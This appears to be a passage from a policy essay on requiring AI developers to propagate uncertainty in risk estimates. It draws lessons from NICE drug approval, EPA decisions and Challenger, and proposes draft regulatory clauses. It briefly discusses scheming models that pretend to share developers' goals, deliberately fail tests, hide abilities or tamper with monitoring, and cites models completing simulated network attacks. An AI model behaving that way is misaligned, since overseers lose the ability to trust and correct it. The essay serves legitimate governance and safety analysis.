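Approving the drug is better than refusing it, since the average net benefit is positive. But if approval would prevent the trial, waiting is worth about four times as much. If the trial can go ahead either way, immediate approval is slightly better. But if the NHS also has to spend £3 million on start-up costs that it can't recover, waiting is better, because the NHS then pays only if the drug turns out to be worth using.

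*Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) turned this reasoning into a seven-point checklist for NICE. Besides approving or rejecting a treatment, NICE could approve it while research continues, or allow it only for patients in a study. The paper concluded that the right choice depends only partly on whether the treatment looks cost-effective on average. If approval would prevent the research or commit the NHS to large irrecoverable costs, NICE might need to restrict even a treatment that looks cost-effective.

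### How conditional approval turned out

England has tried conditional approval on a large scale for cancer drugs. The Cancer Drugs Fund began in 2010 to pay for drugs that NICE had not recommended, and its spending rose from £200 million to over £400 million in three years. Since a 2016 reform, NICE has used the fund for managed access to drugs that might be cost-effective but need more evidence. This access normally lasts up to two years before NICE decides again.

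Morrell and colleagues doubted that two years of data from ordinary patients would resolve the most common uncertainties. One was long-term survival, which takes more than two years to measure. Another was how the drug compares with the treatment patients in England would otherwise get. Making that comparison usually requires a randomised trial, because doctors choose different treatments for different kinds of patients.

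Early results support their doubts. In *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues, who all work at NICE, randomly sampled 12 of the fund's drugs. NICE had named 30 uncertainties when these drugs entered the fund. By the time it reassessed the drugs, 11 of the uncertainties were resolved, 5 partly resolved and 14 not resolved at all.

*Bridging the Uncertainty* covers 24 NICE reassessments of conditionally approved drugs between February 2022 and March 2025, of which 23 led to a positive recommendation, five of them for a narrower group of patients. The median time from conditional approval to routine funding was 43.6 months. The high approval rate doesn't prove that NICE was too lenient, since it had selected drugs that were plausibly good value. But the argument for conditional approval depends on NICE being willing to withdraw a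 drug if the results are bad, and these figures provide little evidence that it is.

NICE also made little use of the data. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies and reviewers rarely put the survival data from the fund into the economic model when NICE reassessed a drug. When analysts did this for a set of past appraisals, they found that patients in the fund had often died sooner than those in the trials. The cost per QALY rose by at least 20% in five cases, and Claire and colleagues thought the new figures would probably have influenced 5 of the 11 decisions. The analysts had chosen many of the cases because the new data differed from the trials, so the proportion of decisions affected is probably lower among all drugs in the fund.

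Conditional approval may also encourage companies to apply early. Latimer, Duffield and Grieve studied 301 cancer appraisals from 2011 to 2023 and found increasing use of immature survival data, meaning data from trials in which at most half of the patients had died. Appraisals based on such data were more likely to end in provisional approval. An AI developer that could release a model on condition of later testing would have a similar reason to delay testing.

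### Seven former officials and a close decision

NICE's documents show what a committee decided but not how each member read the figures. Krupnick, Morgenstern and colleagues (2006), in *Not a Sure Thing*, studied this directly by giving a mock briefing to seven former senior officials of EPA. The officials had to choose between doing nothing and two limits on nitrogen oxides, a type of air pollution from power stations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

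| Estimate for 2025 | Intermediate limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths avoided | 254 (65 to 443) | 466 (122 to 810) |
| Cost | $710 million | $1,340 million |
| Net benefit | $10 million (−$455 million to $474 million) | $11 million (−$831 million to $854 million) |

The intermediate and strict limits each had about a 53% chance of producing a net benefit. Three officials chose the intermediate limit, mainly because it carried less risk of a large mistake and left room to do more later. One chose the strict limit for its possible health gains, and another would have prepared both options but recommended the strict one. A sixth was torn between the two and would have let politics decide. The last preferred to do nothing, because the net benefits were close to zero and very uncertain.

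The same distribution therefore led to several different decisions. This is unsurprising, because Krupnick and colleagues had adjusted the options to make the choice close. The briefing can't show whether officials would give up a clearly better average result to avoid uncertainty.

How the briefing presented the uncertainty also seemed to matter. Most of the officials said that a graph with a bell-shaped curve for each option made them lean towards the intermediate limit, whose curve was narrower. They had much more trouble with cumulative curves, which show the probability that the result is below each possible value. Only one had seen such a curve before, and most didn't find it helpful even after an explanation. An exceedance curve presents the same information as the probability that the result is above each value, so AI company boards might well struggle with it too.

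Four officials found it very helpful to see which inputs caused most of the uncertainty, and some asked about this before the briefing covered it. One explained that officials can choose between population forecasts but can't do much about uncertain science. Several were troubled that the cost was given without a range. Readers of an AI risk estimate would probably want the same breakdown and a list of what the developer left out.

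One said the answer was not in the graphs, and all seven said they would need more information for a real decision, such as the cost of comparable rules and who would oppose the limit.

### Do ranges reduce trust?

Some decision makers don't want a range. *Are Decisionmakers at Home on the Range?* (Krupnick, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2006) quotes Christine Todd Whitman, a former head of EPA, who was frustrated when scientists gave her a range such as 5 to 25 parts per billion. She would ask them to "please just tell me at which point you are safe". But the scientists couldn't answer that from the evidence alone, because the answer also depends on how much risk is acceptable.

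Krupnick and colleagues also reviewed psychological research on how people respond to uncertainty. They found some evidence that decision makers lose confidence in an analysis when it emphasizes uncertainty more. One of the seven officials reacted this way, saying the wide range for deaths raised questions about the quality of the underlying studies. That may be the right reaction if the studies are weak. All seven still found the uncertainty information helpful, and some wanted to see everything a critic might use against them.

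However, ranges had a political drawback. One official pointed out that opponents such as OMB could seize on the low end. An AI developer that published a range while its competitors published only the word "low" could face the same problem, even if its model was no more dangerous than theirs.

Using words instead of numbers avoids this drawback by hiding the range. If a developer defined "likely" as a probability of at least 67%, readers would agree on what the word means, but they still couldn't combine a chain of claims like Anthropic's four "likely" steps into a useful probability. Research reviewed by Krupnick and colleagues also shows that different descriptions of the same probabilities can lead people to different choices, and that experts are as susceptible to this as anyone else.

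### The number that overruled the engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 1986 Challenger disaster as an example of managers trusting numbers too much. Engineers had feared that the O-rings, seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, would not work properly in the cold.

Propagating the uncertainty might have helped, but only if the analysis included the engineers' objection. Suppose, using invented figures, that managers put the chance of losing a spacecraft at one in 100,000 per launch, and that the spacecraft has flown 25 times without a loss. That record is consistent with a risk of up to about 11% per flight, so the managers' estimate must depend almost entirely on a model. Propagating the uncertainty in the model's inputs might give a range from one in a million to one in 10,000, but that range would not account for the effect of temperature unless the model did.

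Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that cold makes the seals unreliable, and that if it does, one cold launch in ten would end in disaster. The overall risk of a cold launch is then about 2%, or 2,000 times the managers' estimate. Even if the managers gave the engineers' theory only a 1% chance of being right, the risk would be about one in 1,000.

Managers who were determined to launch could still have chosen a weight of 0.01%, which would only have doubled their original estimate. But they would at least have had to write that figure down and defend it to the engineers. A rule against launching outside the temperature range where the seals had proved reliable would have been harder to get around, and would not have required anyone to agree on a probability.

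## What should a requirement for frontier AI contain, and what speaks against one?

Like a minimum launch temperature, AI developers' capability thresholds are practical because nobody has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is to apply them. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk remains below it, or whether the safeguards it triggers are strong enough. Propagating uncertainty would help answer those questions, but the objections to requiring it are strongest where developers have the least data.

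### Numerical risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for limiting risk directly, as other industries do. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

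Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and rely mainly on capability thresholds set that way. Crossing a risk threshold could still have consequences short of a ban, such as requiring the developer to run more tests or notify a regulator that could veto the release.

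At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies committed to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but the commitment allowed them to define it by capabilities alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 10% on whether it stated its risk tolerance at least partly with probabilities. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not specify how likely such harm could be before OpenAI would consider it unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues object that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests making a threshold more specific by combining several elements, so that "meaningful uplift" might become, for example, a rise of two percentage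 points in the success rate of ransomware gangs.

Anterola and colleagues came closer to a rule that a regulator could apply. Under their minimum threshold for cyber risk, a developer has to strengthen its safeguards if its AI model completes all 32 steps of a test attack on a simulated corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Two models released in April 2026 completed the attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's own threshold triggered extra safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

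To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering their rule, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts fixed in advance. A regulator should fix it, because a developer could avoid triggering the rule by testing less.

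They also estimated that ordinary public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year of additional cyber harm. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. These are point estimates, and the researchers left Monte Carlo simulation for later. Varying only the yearly cost of cybercrime across their tenfold range moves the additional harm from $14 billion to $136 billion and the permitted access from 7.4% to 0.7%. The estimated harm from public access stays above $1 billion across the whole range, but the target for the safeguards varies tenfold.

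### Would companies produce convincing safety cases?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that he doesn't expect companies to make serious safety cases for the risks that worry him most, and that a company that couldn't make one would very likely carry on anyway. He has estimated that a company that builds AI better than top human experts within four years would have a less than 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case, meaning a thorough argument that the risk is very low.

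Such a case would have to show that even the most capable governments couldn't steal the model. It would also have to address scheming, where a model pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing its own. Suppose tests reduced the chance of scheming to 4%, and the limit on the chance of a resulting catastrophe were 0.2%. The developer would then have to show that its other safeguards would stop a scheming model at least 95% of the time, probably without a real one to test them on.

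Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the evidence for and against danger. He worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He acknowledges the counterargument that developers should bear the burden of proof, and that without a safety case, a lack of evidence could look like permission to proceed. He agrees about the burden of proof, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones. Feakins and colleagues think his criticism applies to how the AI field has used safety cases, because a proper safety case would collect evidence about risk throughout development.

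Uncertainty propagation avoids part of this dispute, because a developer can report a 17% chance of exceeding a limit without arguing that its model is safe. But Greenblatt's prediction is a serious problem for a binding limit. If no company can meet the limit and none would stop voluntarily, the limit will have no effect unless the government is willing to halt releases.

### Do numbers built on judgement mislead?

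Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company could use the uncertainty to produce the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

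Supporters can reply that verbal ratings depend on the same judgements as numerical estimates. A developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes that level down, and a number helps critics find where they disagree. This is a good argument for using numbers rather than words, but it doesn't show that the number should decide whether a release goes ahead.

Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the overall estimate. For a biological attack, different people could estimate the chances of planning it, obtaining the materials, producing enough of them, preparing them for use and releasing them. This doesn't remove biases that the assessors share. If all five estimates were 50% too high, their product would be about 7.6 times the correct value.

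### Lawsuits and attackers

A developer might fear that somebody would quote its estimate in court after an accident. "A 3% chance of catastrophe" looks worse than "low", even if the developer meant the same thing. Greenblatt describes a related problem with placing outside reviewers inside a company. Staff may share less evidence of risk with each other if they expect it to appear in a report that makes the company look bad.

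Publishing the details of a risk model could also help attackers find the weakest safeguards. In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic redacted text that could increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets. It gave the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A regulator could largely address the concern about attackers by using the same arrangement.

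The legal worry is harder to answer. If every developer had to publish a figure, an honest developer would at least not look worse than its competitors. A legislature could also stop courts from treating a good-faith estimate as an admission of fault, but that might make it harder for victims to prove that a company knew about a danger. Neither measure helps if staff avoid looking for bad news, so a rule would also have to require certain tests.

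### Staff time and the pace of releases

Greenblatt calls detailed risk reports with outside review "somewhat expensive and complex". The people qualified to write them would often be improving safeguards otherwise.

But the work can also improve safety research. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says his team had already written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models, but that having to work with current models and the company's actual security and evidence changed its focus "quite dramatically" and usefully. This is one team's opinion of its own work, and the benefit came from examining real systems rather than running simulations.

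For some risks, a developer can keep up with releases by reusing most of its risk model. A regulator could require a full expert study once a year and, before each major release, a rerun of the risk model with new test results. This would work fairly well for familiar cyberattacks, where a new AI model mainly changes a few inputs. It would work badly if a new AI model created dangers that the old risk model left out, which is also when an accurate estimate would matter most.

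Greenblatt is sympathetic to delaying the most demanding version until AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster or can do the job of some entry-level technical staff. The first condition may already hold, since METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold based on doubling the pace of progress.

### Would a mandate lock in immature methods?

Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. Buhl and colleagues say the methods for AI safety cases are at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that the usual tools for choosing between options are largely untested for frontier AI. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify.

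A law could, however, require developers to account for correlations without prescribing a method. It could leave the technical details to guidance that a regulator can revise, as NICE has revised its own several times. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for risk thresholds, which leave developers free to choose and improve their safeguards.

This mostly answers the objection, but a flexible rule is harder to enforce. Koessler and colleagues warn that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check each company's estimates and might have to make their own.

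### Is evidence scarcer than analysis?

Cotra and Greenblatt emphasize collecting evidence more than drawing precise conclusions from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* supports this emphasis for safeguards, many of which are so new that they have little or no record of working in real use.

A simulation can't make up for a trial that was too small, and biological risk is a good example. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models improved people's scores on biological protocols. The scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's threshold of 2. According to Anterola and colleagues, the trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between the two models could be noise.

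Analysis can show which evidence to collect, though. Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into stages and found that most tests measure help with planning and information, where AI models already do very well. Almost nobody has measured how much AI helps with the main obstacles, which are obtaining materials, turning them into a weapon and delivering it. They proposed a future threshold based on the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success, but the data to calculate it don't exist yet.

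They found that gap by drawing up the stages of an attack, without running a simulation, so the objection is partly right. Where there is hardly any data, a developer should spend its next month on better tests, and a rule that required a distribution but no new tests would prioritize the wrong work.

### How much to require for each type of claim

A single level of obligation for all AI risks would be too weak for some claims and impossible to meet credibly for others.

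| Type of claim | Disclosure | Propagation | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, with some data | Test results and a range for every input | A full calculation | Extra review if the estimated risk is above the threshold, and binding limits on measured safeguard failures |
| Misalignment, with almost no data | Incidents, test results and reasons for doubt | Rough probabilities for the main claims and the premises they share | Restrictions after specified warning signs, but no limit on the calculated total |
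| Faster AI research | The measured pace of progress, in confidence if necessary | A forecast up to the next report | Binding action if the forecast shows too high a chance of crossing the threshold |

For misuse, a regulator can set binding limits on what testers can measure. It could require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts get past the safeguards, which testers could show with about 300 independent attempts that all fail. The full estimate of harm also depends on how many people will attempt an attack, which testers can't measure, so a high estimate should trigger further review instead of an automatic ban. Regulators can apply this approach to cyber risk sooner than to biological risk, because there is far more data on ordinary cybercrime.

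A limit on the calculated risk of misalignment would be close to arbitrary. Two competent reviewers could study the same evidence and disagree on whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 5%. With a limit of 1%, the decision would depend on which reviewer the regulator believed. Rough probabilities are still worth requiring, because they show when several claims depend on the same premise, as many of Anthropic's depend on the claim that its models can't hide their abilities. Instead of using a limit, regulators could base decisions on observable warning signs, such as a model deliberately failing a test or tampering with its monitoring, but they would miss a model that was good enough at hiding them.

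The pace of AI research is easier to measure than misalignment, but a rule that waits for the measurement could apply too late. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. By the time a developer had confirmed that it had crossed this threshold, it would have made 15 months of normal progress. A rule should therefore apply earlier, for example when the developer sees more than a 10% chance of crossing the threshold before its next report. The developer would have little reason to make that forecast honestly, so outsiders with access to its internal data would have to check it.

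### Draft clauses

Each clause below responds to a failure in drug appraisal, nuclear regulation or banking, or in the invented catastrophe example.

| Draft clause | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The developer must list every input it fixed or left out, and justify each choice. | Fixing one uncertain input in the catastrophe example moved the mean from above the threshold to below it. |
| The developer must model correlations between inputs, or show the results for several assumed correlations. | Only 1 of 15 university reports for NICE accounted for correlations. |
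| The developer must include at least one rival risk model and report each model's result. | A different survival curve cut the chance that a defibrillator was cost-effective from 67% to 6%. |
| The developer must hand over a runnable risk model with its code and input files. | The Department of Energy loaded the wrong files for its nuclear waste simulation, which nobody could have seen from the results. |
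| Outside reviewers must rerun the risk model and try other assumptions. | Of 41 models that drug companies submitted to NICE, 39 had reported errors. |
| The regulator must name the statistic that the developer compares with the threshold. | In the catastrophe example, the median passed and the mean failed. |
| The developer must record forecasts that outsiders can score within months. | Banks' risk models looked accurate on average but understated losses in the financial crisis. |

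The clause on excluded inputs could produce a long list of trivial omissions. A regulator could limit the clause to inputs that could plausibly change the decision, and let reviewers add any that the developer missed.

Reviewers should supply the rival model, or at least approve it, because a developer could otherwise pick one that gives nearly the same answer as its own. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly proposes reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's originators meant it to replace the safety case, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. A rival model is a smaller demand than a risk case because it needs only a second calculation with a different structure, such as one in which all the safeguards fail at once, and the weight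 at which that second model would change the decision.

For misuse, the regulator should probably compare the mean risk estimate with the threshold, as the NRC does, and have the developer also publish the probability that the risk exceeds the threshold. The regulator also has to specify the baseline for measuring risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that many developers report only marginal risk, the increase over a baseline such as their previous model. If each of five releases adds 20% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total risk ends up about 2.5 times as high.

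The regulator should choose the forecasting questions and publish the scores, so that readers know how much to trust the developer's other estimates.

### Where the rule could sit and who could check it

The EU's Code of Practice is the most natural place for these clauses, since its signatories already agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. A revised Code could specify how developers must calculate that margin.

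California's SB 53 would need more change. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so no authority can enforce a minimum standard across companies. A developer could make the clauses enforceable by adding them to its framework, but it could also remove them later. An amendment could require every framework to include them. OpenAI uses one framework for both California and the EU, so a change to the rules in either place could affect its practice in both.

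Either version would also have to cover internal testing and use, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI says its framework applies to its released models and, only in some cases, to internal ones.

Much of the checking could follow Greenblatt's proposal for outside review. Several groups with different views would examine the unredacted report, comment on the redactions and ask for more information. They would have to show that they could keep secrets, and might have to agree not to take money from any AI company for the next five years. Under a mandatory rule, the regulator should choose and pay the reviewers, as NICE does.

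The regulator could also draw on government intelligence about potential attackers to set a standard distribution for the number of attempts, and require every developer to use it. Developers would then no longer choose one of the most uncertain and easily manipulated inputs, and their results would be easier to compare.

Developers may not oppose every part of such a requirement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports common transparency frameworks, stronger public institutions to test models before release, and independent assessments. The same institutions could check a risk model, though supporting these measures does not amount to support for publishing probabilities or accepting a binding limit.

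The shortage of qualified reviewers may be the biggest practical obstacle. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review safety cases, and checking a simulation takes additional skills. A European consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research group, has some of that expertise. Within the consortium, SaferAI is responsible for modelling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A regulator could start with cyber misuse, where the data are best, and run the process for a year without penalties.
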